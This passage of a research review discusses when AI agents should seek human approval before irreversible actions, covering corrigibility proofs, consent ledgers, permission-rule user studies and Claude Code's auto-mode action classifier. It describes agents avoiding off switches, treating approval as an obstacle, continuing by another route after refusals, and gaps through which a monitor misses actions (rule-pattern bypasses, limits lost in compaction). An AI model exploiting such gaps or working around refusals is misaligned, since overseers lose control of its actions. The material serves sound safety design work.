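*Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) favors putting rules inside the model's reasoning over enforcing them externally. The agent consults four layers of rules before each consequential action, then proceeds, corrects itself or escalates. The paper reports that this produces more consistent compliance than external enforcement, but acknowledges that the model can decide the same case differently on different runs. That inconsistency is a problem for irreversible actions because a wrong decision on a single run can't be undone.

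### Ranking safety above usefulness

Another version changes the utility itself. In a ranked, or lexicographic, utility, each option has a safety score and a usefulness score, and the agent compares them as a dictionary orders words, looking at the second letter only when the first letters match:

x is better than y if safety(x) > safety(y), or if safety(x) = safety(y) and usefulness(x) > usefulness(y).

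In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon use a ranking to make an agent obey a shutdown command. They want the agent never to block a shutdown the human has ordered and never to cause one the human hasn't ordered. They also want preferences about shutdown to be independent of preferences about tasks. If the set of options is finite and the preferences are consistent, this independence makes the total utility the sum of a shutdown part and a task part. They prove that the agent can then meet the first two requirements in every case only if the shutdown part depends on what the human has just ordered.

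A designer could make an agent put obedience first by giving it a bonus for obeying that is larger than anything it could gain by disobeying, but gains add up across tasks, so the designer would have to know in advance how many tasks there will be. If disobeying can gain at most 10 on one task, a bonus of 11 is enough for that task, but an agent with three tasks left could gain 30. With an infinite bonus, the agent could no longer tell a good task from a bad one, because infinity plus 3 equals infinity plus 7. A ranked pair of scores avoids both problems because the agent compares options on obedience first and uses the task score only to break ties.

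The three researchers recommend building in the top level and learning only the lower level from preferences. If the training data leave out whether the human had ordered a shutdown, the agent learns whichever preference was more common. An approval record can mislead an agent in the same way. For example, a user might approve 500 deletions and refuse three because those files had no backup. If the record doesn't mention backups, the agent will learn that deletions are almost always fine.

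Their proof covers obedience to a clear command, not irreversible actions. To extend it, a designer could set the top-ranked score to 1 if the agent takes no irreversible step without permission and 0 otherwise. The same ranking logic would apply, but "irreversible step" is much vaguer than "shut down".

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, includes reversibility directly. A corrigible agent is one that lets people correct it or switch it off. Nayebi's agent maximises

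U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅,

where U₁ rewards waiting for human approval, U₂ keeping the off switch working, U₃ telling the truth, U₄ leaving other goals as achievable as before, and U₅ being useful. Nayebi calls this lexicographic, but it is a weighted sum that behaves like a ranking under certain conditions. Usefulness has to stay between −B and B, and the weights need large enough gaps between them. For reversibility to outweigh usefulness, for example, α₄|c| must be greater than 2Bα₅, where |c| is the smallest penalty for an action that closes off other goals and 2B is the largest possible difference in usefulness. If B = 10 and |c| = 0.5, weights of 73, 43, 42, 41 and 1 satisfy all the conditions.

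Nayebi proves that, in a single round, the best policy for such an agent is always to wait for approval, keep its off switch working, tell the truth and avoid lasting side effects, and to be as useful as it can within those limits. The result holds however often the human makes mistakes and whatever each side knows. It therefore avoids the problem Garber and colleagues found, in which an agent sometimes does best by avoiding its off switch.

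The guarantee is strong because U₁, the top-ranked term, is +1 for waiting and −1 for acting, whatever the action is. The agent therefore waits for approval before moving a file to the Trash, just as it does before erasing one. Reversibility is fourth in the ranking and never determines whether the agent asks. A designer who wanted prompts only before irreversible actions would have to change U₁ and prove the guarantee again. Nayebi's further proof that the human benefits on average assumes that the human is vigilant enough to refuse every action they expect to leave them worse off. Someone who has to approve every action is unlikely to stay that vigilant.

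Nayebi also considers an agent that has learned these utilities imperfectly. The probability of a safety failure in one round is at most Cε, where ε combines the errors in learning and planning and C depends on the weights. With the weights above, C is about 3, so an ε of 0.01 allows a failure rate of up to 3% per round. Part of ε is the largest error in the learned utility over all possible situations. A low bound therefore requires the learned utility to be accurate even in rare situations that never appeared in the data, where its accuracy is in doubt.

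The conditions are much harder to meet for tasks with many steps. Nayebi requires each safety margin to be greater than 2Sd/(1 − d), where d is the weight the agent gives to the next step relative to the current one, and S is α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅. The margin for reversibility is less than α₄, while S is more than 4α₄ because α₄ is the smallest of the four safety weights. Both can be true only if 8d/(1 − d) is below 1, so d must be below 1/9. An agent that plans through a long task gives later steps far more weight than that, so the multi-step guarantee does not cover it. As with the finite bonus, gains from later steps add up until they exceed any fixed margin.

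### A minimum error cost for each class of action

A milder version keeps the ordinary calculation but limits what approvals can change. The designer or the user sets a minimum error cost for each class of action, and the agent uses whichever is larger, the minimum or its own estimate:

L = max(L inferred from behaviour, L minimum for the class),

and asks when p < 1 − c/L.

Approvals can still make the agent more confident that an action is right, and refusals can raise L, but no number of approvals can lower L below the minimum for a class of action. Someone who already accepts that people have to supply L could adopt this rule with few reservations.

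*CATWAY* (2026) uses a fixed table of penalties for a robot that can execute a command, ask about it or refuse it. The penalty is 20 for executing an unsafe command and 4 for refusing a clear one. Asking has a penalty of 1 if the command was clear and 2 if it was unsafe. If every command is either clear or unsafe, and the chance that it is unsafe is u, the expected penalty is 20u for executing and 1 + u for asking. The robot should therefore execute whenever u is below 1/19, or about 5%. That would be reckless if an unsafe command could injure someone, so the protection depends on how well the penalties are set.

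Routine approvals can also still eventually remove the prompt. A minimum of 200 gives a threshold of 0.995, and after about 600 similar actions without an error, the agent would be 95% sure it had reached that threshold. Whether this is a flaw depends on whether the actions really were similar.

### Permission that benefits cannot outweigh

*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) argues that a large penalty is the wrong way to represent missing permission. Suppose acting without authorisation carries a penalty of 1,000. The agent will still act whenever it expects to gain more than 1,000, and sometimes it will expect that much only because it has badly overestimated the benefit. The penalty is therefore least likely to stop the agent when it overestimates the benefit most.

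In their model, the agent may take an action only if it meets two conditions:

the user has authorised it, and P(severe loss > H) ≤ ε,

where H is the largest acceptable loss and ε is the largest acceptable chance of exceeding it. The agent maximises utility only among the actions that remain. A ledger records what the user has authorised, for what purpose and until when. Only a verified event, such as consent or its withdrawal, can change the ledger. A hundred accepted suggestions make it more likely that the user would agree to the next one, but they do not amount to permission. Asking for permission can remain available even when acting is not.

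A ledger of verified consent separates what someone has agreed to from what they would probably agree to, while an inferred utility treats the two alike. A house guest may be right that the host would lend them the car, but they should still ask. Entries in the ledger also need expiry dates, because old instructions may no longer apply. *SafeCommit* (2026) describes a deletion that access control permits and a confidence score may favour, because the agent has retrieved an old instruction from memory. But the ledger is only as reliable as the prompts used to fill it. If someone clicks "always allow" to get rid of a prompt, the ledger records verified consent to many actions they may never have considered.

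### Deleting an old archive

Suppose a user asks an agent to free up disk space, and the agent finds an old archive with no other copy. From the approval record, it infers a 99.5% chance that the user wants the archive permanently deleted, and that a mistake would be as bad as 100 interruptions. The threshold for deleting without asking is therefore 99%, so an agent that relies only on its estimate will delete the archive.

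All three rules prevent this. Permanent deletion is on the "or" rule's list. Under the ranked utility, deleting without permission scores 0 on safety and asking scores 1. If the minimum loss for wrongly erasing a user's data is set at 10,000, the threshold for acting rises to 99.99%, and the expected loss is 50 from acting and 1 from asking. The rules give different results when the circumstances change.

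| Situation | "Or" rule | Ranked utility | Minimum L of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request as described | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| More routine approvals raise p to 99.995% | Ask | Ask | Delete |
| The user has just ordered the permanent deletion of this archive, which raises p to 99.995% | Ask again | Delete | Delete |
| Nobody can answer, p is still 99.5%, and a full disk will ruin a job worth 500 | Wait | Leave the archive | Delete |

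A designer can remove the repeated question in the third row by adding an exception for recent, specific permission, but the disagreement in the last row is deeper. With the minimum error cost, the agent deletes the archive because it expects to lose 50 by deleting it and about 498 by leaving it alone. With the ranked utility, it would leave the archive alone even if the job were worth 5 million. The minimum error cost gives the better answer if 10,000 is about right. But if the archive holds the only records of a business and is worth a million, the expected loss from deleting it is 5,000, and deleting it to save a job worth 500 is a serious mistake.

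### Tiny risks under a strict ranking

If safety strictly outranks usefulness, usefulness matters only when two options are exactly equally safe, which is rare if the safety score accounts for probabilities. Benavoli and colleagues describe a robot sent by car to fetch coffee. Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so a robot that ranks "do not kill" above everything else may refuse to go. Similarly, renaming a file might break a program that nobody remembers, so an agent that put avoiding irreversible harm first would leave every file unchanged.

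They reply by reserving the top level for instructions that are clear and have predictable effects, such as a shutdown command, and by providing a safe state to fall back on. Switching off an aircraft's autopilot is acceptable because a qualified pilot is there to take over. They think the approach can extend to vaguer requirements if similar arrangements exist, but acknowledge that this is much harder. Limiting the top level in this way excludes most of the cases that a rule for irreversible actions is meant to cover, since few users have the equivalent of a pilot standing by.

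A cut-off like the one Tang and colleagues use is more practical. The agent ignores any chance of severe loss below ε and weighs usefulness as usual. But small risks accumulate. If ε is one in a million and an agent takes 1,000 actions a day at that limit, the chance of at least one severe loss within a year is about 31%, assuming the risks are independent. A cut-off also treats all losses above H alike, whether the agent destroys one archive or a whole company's records.

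A more basic problem with the cut-off is that it relies on the agent's own estimate of the probability of disaster, so it never applies if the agent has wrongly ruled a disaster out. The separate requirement for authorisation does not depend on that estimate, so it is the user's main protection when the estimate is wrong.

### Degrees of irreversibility

Nearly every action is irreversible in some respect. An agent can't unsend an email, moving a file and putting it back may change its timestamp, and even asking for approval takes time that the user can't get back. Taken literally, a rule to "ask before anything irreversible" would require the agent to ask before nearly everything it does.

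Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, define reversibility relative to a budget rather than as a yes-or-no property. An action is strongly reversible within a budget k if the agent has a plan that is certain to restore the earlier state within that budget, whatever happens along the way. It is weakly reversible within k if the agent can restore that state within the budget when things go well. They suggest that an agent could treat actions that are strongly reversible within a small budget as low-risk, and get human approval for actions that are not strongly reversible within an acceptable budget.

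In their example, each step a shopping agent takes costs 1, except returning an item, which costs 10. The agent can always undo adding an item to the cart for 1. Undoing an order means getting the item back into the cart, which costs at least 3 if the order hasn't shipped (cancel, search, add) and at least 12 if it has (return, search, add). The item may become unavailable each time the agent tries to add it again, so the cost has no upper limit, and the agent should ask before ordering.

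This makes the objection a matter of degree and fits well with minimum error costs. If the agent can certainly undo an action for k, and someone notices the mistake before it does other harm, L is about k. For adding an item to the cart, k and c are both 1, so the threshold is 0 and the agent never needs to ask.

This gives up the simplicity that made the rule attractive, because someone has to list the possible outcomes of each action, put a cost on every step and choose the budget. The definition can also differ from what the user cares about. A user who changes their mind about an order usually wants a refund and doesn't need the item back in the cart, so the cost of undoing it is 10 at most. The model also has no probabilities, so an item that is almost always in stock counts the same as one that almost never is.

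### When halting does the damage

Suppose the old archive is in cloud storage instead, and the provider will erase it at midnight unless someone pays a non-refundable $20 to renew the account. Paying is irreversible, and so is doing nothing. An agent that treats halting as the safe choice will lose the archive to save $20.

The usual reply is that the agent should ask rather than simply refuse. *CATWAY*'s table reflects this, with a penalty of 4 for refusing a clear command and only 1 for asking about it. Nayebi goes further and gives an agent that switches itself off the same −1 as one that acts without approval, so the agent can't avoid the penalty by halting on its own initiative. However, the proof of net benefit assumes that shutting down does not, on average, harm the human. That assumption is reasonable for an agent that writes reports, but not for one halfway through moving a database.

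Asking works only if someone answers before midnight. If nobody does, the "or" rule gives the agent no further guidance. A ranked utility can also count harm from inaction, but then both options break the top-level requirement. The agent then has to compare how likely and how bad the two harms are, using the same estimates the ranking was supposed to override. A minimum error cost has to apply to inaction too, or it will push the agent towards doing nothing. With any of these rules, someone has to decide beforehand what the agent should do if no answer comes, and that depends on how much the archive matters to its owner.

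## The case for asking users directly about high-stakes actions

The owner of an old archive usually knows how much it matters, while an agent has to guess. People who favour asking directly think the agent should ask the owner before the archive is in danger. The owner might set a standing limit, such as "never permanently delete anything in this folder". They might leave an advance instruction, such as "if this account is about to expire and you can't reach me, pay up to $50 to renew it". They could also say how much risk they are willing to take in general, to guide the agent where no limit or instruction applies.

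Supporters of this view accept learning from approvals for routine work and object only to extending what the agent learns there to actions with much higher stakes. An approval record doesn't show how much worse it would be to lose a database than a draft, but the user can explain this if the agent asks which files are irreplaceable. The questions are also a small burden compared with the losses they might prevent. If answering 20 questions at the start is as bad as 20 interruptions, asking them is worthwhile as long as there is more than a 1 in 5,000 chance that an answer will prevent a loss as bad as 100,000 interruptions. Instructions given in advance also apply when the user is asleep and can't answer a prompt.

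All of this assumes that people can say what they want, and that they will still want it when the situation arises.

### The limits that practitioners state

Many people who work with agents say they already have firm limits. *Let the Agent Do It?* draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners, held between June and August 2026, and on a survey designed from those interviews, which 115 practitioners completed. The questions about permissions went only to respondents who had noticed an agent asking for permission, and 107 answered them.

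Of these people, 61.7% would never let an agent see sensitive data, 58.9% ruled out access to email or other personal information, and 56.1% ruled out root access, which gives control over the whole machine. Only 23.4% would never allow deletion, although 69.2% were less likely to approve it than other requests. The difference may reflect how easily people can recover from each mistake. One interviewee relies on backups and version control to restore deleted files, but nobody can take back leaked data. The researchers recommend that prompts show whether and how an action can be undone.

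An approval record would be a poor way to discover these limits. Someone who would never grant root access may never have been asked for it, so the record contains no refusal. The recorded approvals may not be deliberate, since 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. The researchers think the true share is probably higher, and advise against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences. Someone who keeps clicking "allow" may be tired or in a hurry, and may not want the system to repeat that choice for them.

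About half of the respondents (50.5%) set constraints before the agent starts, such as directories it may not touch. But even a clear refusal can fail to convey what the user meant. One interviewee refused several requests while an agent was debugging. The agent stopped asking and carried on another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach was consistent with the refusals. The researchers therefore want users to be able to rule out a whole approach as well as a single action. For example, a user could forbid anything that requires their password, not just reading the file that contains it.

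The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, and ticking "never" in a survey is easy. The figures show that people have limits in mind, but not that they would keep to them when they had a task to finish.

### Asking how much risk a user will accept

Standing limits don't cover most actions, so an agent also needs some idea of how cautious to be with the rest. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, examines how an agent could learn this. It describes two diners who agree on how good two restaurants are and on their chances of getting a table. One takes a 50% chance at the better restaurant, and the other books the mediocre one. An agent that knew only their tastes in food could not choose correctly for both.

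Clatterbuck and colleagues compare three sources of information: what users do, what they say about themselves, and which hypothetical gambles they prefer. Behaviour has several advantages. For example, a record of someone's trades in an investment app doesn't depend on memory, can include the options they passed up, and involves the same kind of decision the agent will make. They also consider real behaviour a better guide than hypothetical gambles, partly because people avoid risk more when the money is real.

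An agent can read too much into a user's behaviour. It may assume the user rejected alternatives they never looked at, and a list of choices doesn't include the reasons for them. People also take different risks in different parts of life. Someone who gets to the airport at the last minute may be very careful with their pension. In a German survey of about 22,000 people, a single trait explained about 60% of the variation in attitudes to risk, so a lot still depends on the domain.

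The report's proposal starts by asking users a question from that survey: how willing are you to take risks, on a scale from 0 to 10? The answer puts the user in one of five classes, each with a ready-made agent. In the report's example, the default is to arrive at the airport three hours before an international flight. Users who answer 0 or 1 get an agent that plans for six hours, and users who answer 9 or 10 get one that plans for one hour. The agent can then adjust to what the user does, but only within one domain, so what it learns from their investments doesn't affect how it handles their health.

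If an agent applied what it learned from approvals only within the same domain, approvals of calendar entries would not make it more willing to spend money, but approvals of small payments could still make it more willing to make large ones. To protect high-stakes actions, a designer would also have to limit learning by the size of the stakes.

More recent evidence supports asking people about themselves rather than asking them to choose between lotteries. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined data from 579,114 people on 358 measures of attitudes to risk. They estimated reliability, the share of the differences between people that is not random error, at 0.61 for self-rated willingness to take risks and only 0.25 for tasks such as choosing between lotteries. People's reports of how often they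 did risky things were about as reliable (0.60) as their self-ratings, so these results are not evidence against learning from real actions. The measures also agreed poorly with one another, so a user's answer on the 0–10 scale may be fairly stable and still be a poor guide to what they would let an agent do.

The answer also doesn't include L, the loss from a mistake. An agent might reasonably become a few times more or less cautious based on the answer, but it would still need to ask how much an unfamiliar folder matters.

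Clatterbuck has since helped to test whether models have steady attitudes to risk, which a menu of ready-made agents would require. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) gave models a choice between a sure sum and a gamble with an even chance of a larger or smaller one. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would give up about 5% of the gamble's average value for certainty when that value was $10, and about 15% when it was $10 million. A user who chose an agent after a trial with small sums could therefore end up with a more cautious one than they wanted. In a version with abstract tokens, four of the nine models took about the same risks for a human as for themselves, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so even when the tokens stood for the person's money. All the gambles had even odds, so the results don't show how models treat a very small chance of disaster.

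### Describing preferences or deciding examples

Many people are also bad at describing what they want. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 people choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI that would choose for them. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 74% of a person's later choices from the earlier ones and 71% from the written instructions, compared with 65% with no information about the person. Two earlier choices could be enough to match the accuracy of the instructions. Instructions that Claude wrote from a person's choices worked about as well as the choices themselves, so the main problem was how people wrote. When the two methods differed in accuracy, 56% of people picked the one that worked better for them, which is not reliably better than chance.

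This is good evidence against relying on what people write, but the gap is only three percentage points, and the experiment was about small gambles. "Never delete this folder" is much easier to put into words than an attitude to risk. The results suggest that an agent should ask users to decide specific cases rather than ask them to describe themselves. During setup, for example, the agent could show the user an archive with no other copy and ask for a decision on whether the agent may ever delete it. The answer would still be hypothetical, but it would at least concern a high-stakes action.

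An agent may have a written instruction that conflicts with a record of choices. When the two led to different predictions in Ellis and Huang's experiment, Claude followed the instruction 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. If models treat limits in the same way, they could follow a long run of approvals over a limit that exists only in the prompt. This risk is another reason to enforce limits outside the model.

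### An experiment with rules that users wrote

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found that people who set their own rules were less well protected. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

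One group approved or refused each action. For a second group, a model let eight actions through and sent the other ten, including all the overreach, to the participant. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five necessary actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside these categories and ran automatically for this group.

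| | Approve every action | Model review | Users' own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After statistical adjustment, people with their own rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than people asked to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). They blocked 14.5 points less than the group with model review, but that difference was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan added participants to the own-rules group after random assignment had ended, which could have distorted the comparison. However, among the originally assigned participants, the gap between the own-rules group and the group that approved each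 action was larger, at 25 points. The groups did not differ reliably in how much control they felt they had.

The rules offered little protection because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Across the 35 people, the assistant attempted 245 overreaching actions. The "ask" rules sent 199 of these to a prompt, and participants approved 133. The "allow" rules let another 15 through, and the "never" rules blocked 31. Participants had therefore approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead when the assistant asked them.

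The reason this group approved so much is unclear. The people most likely to refuse may have chosen "never" and so seen fewer prompts, but that can't be the whole explanation. Even if participants would have refused all 46 actions that their other rules settled, they would have approved 133 of 245, or 54%, which is still a higher rate than in the other two groups. People who had set rules may have assumed that any request that still reached them had passed some kind of check, but the experiment can't test this.

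### Prompts and fixed limits

These results are mainly evidence against rules that prompt the user for a decision. Participants stopped 66 of the 199 overreaching actions covered by "ask" rules, about a third, while "never" rules stopped all 31 that they covered. The "never" rules were certain to do so because participants could not override them during the session, but fixed limits are meant to work that way. The experiment gives no evidence that fixed limits fail, but it shows that people rarely choose them when "ask" is available.

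The private information category is the clearest example of this. Both of its actions were overreach, so choosing "never" would have blocked them without disrupting any task. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never", while 23 chose "ask" and then approved 32 of the 46 requests they received.

Choosing "ask" was still reasonable, since participants didn't know what requests were coming. It also matches what people say they want. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey of 289 US adults, found that people often wanted an agent to do much of the work while they stayed involved or had the final say. A prompt gives users the final say, but it protects them only if they are willing to refuse.

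In Yan's experiment, fixed limits in the form of "never" rules also blocked 11 necessary actions. The deletion category covered both moving a promotional email to the Trash and permanently deleting the timesheet, so anyone who wanted to protect the timesheet also had to forbid the harmless action. A limit on permanent deletion alone would have protected the timesheet while still allowing the agent to move the email.

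The stakes in the experiment were also low. The largest overreaching purchase was $25, and nobody could lose real money or data. Some of the overreach may even have been welcome. In the group with rules, everyone who received a prompt about phoning the airport to confirm the flight approved it. If a company's database were at risk, people might choose "never" more often, or choose "ask" and read the prompt more carefully.

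### What users cannot settle in advance

Some preferences don't occur to people until something goes wrong. Ellis and Huang describe a traveller who asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington but doesn't think to rule out an extremely long layover, and the agent buys a non-refundable ticket with one. A limit on non-refundable purchases would have caught this mistake without the traveller having to foresee it. Limits on broad types of consequence therefore cover more unforeseen cases than lists of specific mistakes, but they also block more actions that the user wants.

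A limit stated in plain language also has to be translated into the commands an agent uses. Yan built a program in which a language model sorts tools into categories by their names and descriptions. On a set that included many ambiguous tools, simulated "never" rules missed 14% of the tools they should have blocked. Because the program sorts whole tools, its rules are as coarse as a per-tool approval setting.

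For files, a designer can avoid this problem by attaching rules to locations. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes YoloFS, a file system in which the user can allow or deny access to a folder, make it read-only, or require a prompt for any access or only for changes. A folder's rule covers everything inside it unless a more specific rule applies, and the agent can't change the rules. These limits are precise, but they depend on a file's location rather than its importance, so an irreplaceable file in the wrong folder gets the wrong rule. Users can also add rules by choosing "Deny and do not ask again" in a prompt. This bases the limits on real cases, but users have to set them mid-task, which is when Yan's participants approved most of the overreach.

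People also change their minds. Before the simulated day began, Yan asked participants about the kinds of actions they would later see. In 56 cases, a participant was then asked to approve an overreaching action of a kind they had said the assistant should never take, and in 24 of those cases they approved it. Some may have had a good reason to reconsider, and others may simply have clicked through, but we can't tell which from the data. Medicine has a similar problem with wishes that patients record in advance. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), a study of AI agents for planning future medical care, notes that people who decide on a patient's behalf often reinterpret or override those wishes under stress or conflict.

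A limit that nobody can waive will sometimes be wrong. A user who has forbidden all payments above $100 might still want the agent to pay $120 to save the archive. But if the user can waive the limit with one click in a prompt, it is no different from an "ask" rule. One compromise is to let users waive a limit only by changing it in the settings, away from the agent's request. This makes each exception more work, but the extra work hardly matters when the stakes are high. Yan also suggests that, before users choose a rule, the software should show them examples of the actions the rule would send back to them.

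These arrangements help only while the user is available. If the archive is about to expire and the user is asleep, the agent can follow only the instructions it already has. If none of them covers the archive, it has to guess L.

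## The case for an independent check of each action

An agent that has to estimate L may do so badly, and the user who could correct it may be asleep or approving prompts without reading them. Some developers conclude that a separate model should evaluate each action before it runs, based on its likely harm and what the user asked for. They don't think the user's past approvals or a click on a prompt should decide whether the action runs.

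OpenAI and Anthropic both offer coding agents that work this way. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain that OpenAI uses a second model because training pushes the main agent to complete the user's task, so it may treat an approval step as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run. In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's own use, agents took 10,000 actions, 720 of which would have required a person's approval. The reviewer allowed 713 of these and refused seven. After the refusals, the agents found a safer route four times and asked the user three times, so people answered three requests instead of 720.

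Users seem to give permission prompts little scrutiny. They approve 97% of them in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), although most of the requests were probably safe. Agents don't reliably judge their own actions either. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), Ji, Zhang and colleagues found that signs of wide or irreversible effects barely made agents less likely to act.

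### How auto mode reviews an action

Anthropic's version is Claude Code's auto mode, which launched on the Team plan in March 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026). On 14 August, it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and Anthropic scheduled the same change for most of its Claude apps in late October. By 12 November, interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

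The software first applies the user's permission rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require the user's approval. It ignores rules that would allow almost anything, such as one that approves every Python command. Next, it lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder, with a few exceptions, because the user can review such edits and reverse them with version control. Most other actions, including most shell commands, go to the classifier.

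The classifier is a language model that receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's commands, including the one it has to judge. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the output of earlier commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent might persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and that the output might contain misleading text. In tests, including this material made the classifier worse at catching overreach. When it received only the commands, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked some actions that users had clearly requested.

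The classifier first gives a quick yes-or-no answer that leans towards blocking. If that answer is to block, it reviews the action again with longer reasoning. Anthropic tested this on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees and 52 real cases of overreach. The quick answer alone blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions. Adding the second review cut that to 0.4%, but raised the share of overreach that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

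By default, the classifier blocks the agent from permanently destroying files that existed before the session, deleting cloud storage data in bulk, or changing the production systems that a live service runs on. It also blocks actions that go beyond the user's request or affect systems the user has not listed as trusted. A clear request can lift most of these blocks. For example, asking the agent to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but asking it to "force-push this branch" does. According to Anthropic's documentation, such an approval normally covers only one action.

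Under these rules, an agent asked to free up disk space should not be able to delete the old archive unless the user names it, even if the user has approved hundreds of other deletions.

### What happens after a block

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way to continue. The user gets a notification and can approve the action. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode resumes once the user approves one of these requests. In an unattended run with no way to ask the user, the agent skips the blocked action and keeps working.

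A mistaken block therefore usually means the agent only has to retry. A block does more damage when delay is harmful, for example if the classifier stops the payment that would keep the cloud archive from expiring. The classifier also reviews only what an agent tries to do, so it can't help if the agent never tries to pay.

Data exfiltration, such as sending the user's code or passwords to an outside destination, is the one kind of action that the classifier should never approve, even at the user's request. To do this, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Users and organisations can add other actions to this category. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, they can also remove the exfiltration rule by replacing the default list with their own.

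Permanent deletion isn't in the never-approve category. Similarly, in *Let the Agent Do It?*, far more practitioners ruled out access to sensitive data than ruled out deletion. Commands that would erase the whole disk or the user's home folder are an exception. By default they don't go to the classifier, and no "allow" rule can approve them in advance.

### The comparison of production sessions

Anthropic compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, and only from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of the harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 0 meant a fully reversible change on the user's own machine, 7 meant harm such as deleting rows from a production database, and 10 meant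 irreversible harm to a whole company.

Harm of severity 7 or above that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Auto mode also did better at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report what share of all sessions it flagged in each mode. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 of the manual ones. About 63 of those would contain serious harm. If the systems also flagged 1,000 auto mode sessions, 24 would contain serious harm. But if they flagged 3,000, 72 would, and auto mode would look slightly worse than manual approval.

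Users also chose their mode, since auto mode was not yet the default. People working on production systems may have kept manual approval, as Anthropic advised, which would make the manual sessions look more harmful. Auto mode sessions may have been longer and given the agent more chances to do damage, which would make auto mode look worse.

Even with manual approval, some actions can run without a person approving them. Nearly half of active command-line users had created a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules, so part of the gap may come from the rules rather than from careless approvals.

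Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and it benefits commercially when agents work longer without interruption. The comparison is some evidence that auto mode does at least as well as ordinary users responding to prompts, but it can't show that switching modes would more than halve serious harm.

### How careful a person would have to be

Whether a person or the classifier should decide depends on which of them misses fewer disasters. Let d be the chance that an action is disastrous, m the share of disasters the classifier misses, and q the share a person would catch. If we ignore the burden of mistaken blocks, the expected loss per action is dmL with the classifier and c + d(1 − q)L with the person. The person does better only if

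q > 1 − m + c/(dL).

With a miss rate of 17%, a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, L = 100,000 and c = 1, the person would have to catch more than 93% of disasters. If L were a million, the figure would fall to 84%, because the interruption would matter less.

A careful expert reviewing a few important changes might reach that level, but someone answering dozens of prompts a day probably wouldn't. Anthropic's 1,053 paid testers fell far short of it when a dangerous command appeared among routine ones. This fits Anthropic's advice that people should still review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Anthropic acknowledged in March that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who already checks every action carefully.

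### One standard for different users

A shared checker applies the same default standard to a hobbyist's test project and a hospital's database. Users also differ in how closely they want to supervise an agent. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% of respondents believe they read permission requests carefully, and some of them may have good reason to prefer their own judgement to the checker's.

Supporters can answer that users are free to adjust the standard. Users can tighten it with an "ask" rule, which forces a prompt even in auto mode, or loosen it by adding exceptions or requesting the risky action by name. Anthropic also lets people write the classifier's rules in ordinary language, so they can specify which databases are sensitive and which servers count as production.

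This is a good answer for people who know what they want and take the time to configure it, but it has the same difficulties as asking users to state their limits in advance. An "ask" rule for commands that begin with "git push" misses a command with an option between "git" and "push". A developer's personal exception can also override an organisation's ordinary block, so an organisation that wants a firm limit has to forbid the action in its permission rules, which apply before the classifier.

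A user can also state a limit in conversation, such as "don't push", and the classifier should block matching actions until the user lifts it. But the classifier finds the limit by rereading the conversation, so the limit can be lost if compaction removes the message that stated it. Yue believed this had happened to her instruction. Anthropic recommends a "deny" rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

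### Mistaken consent

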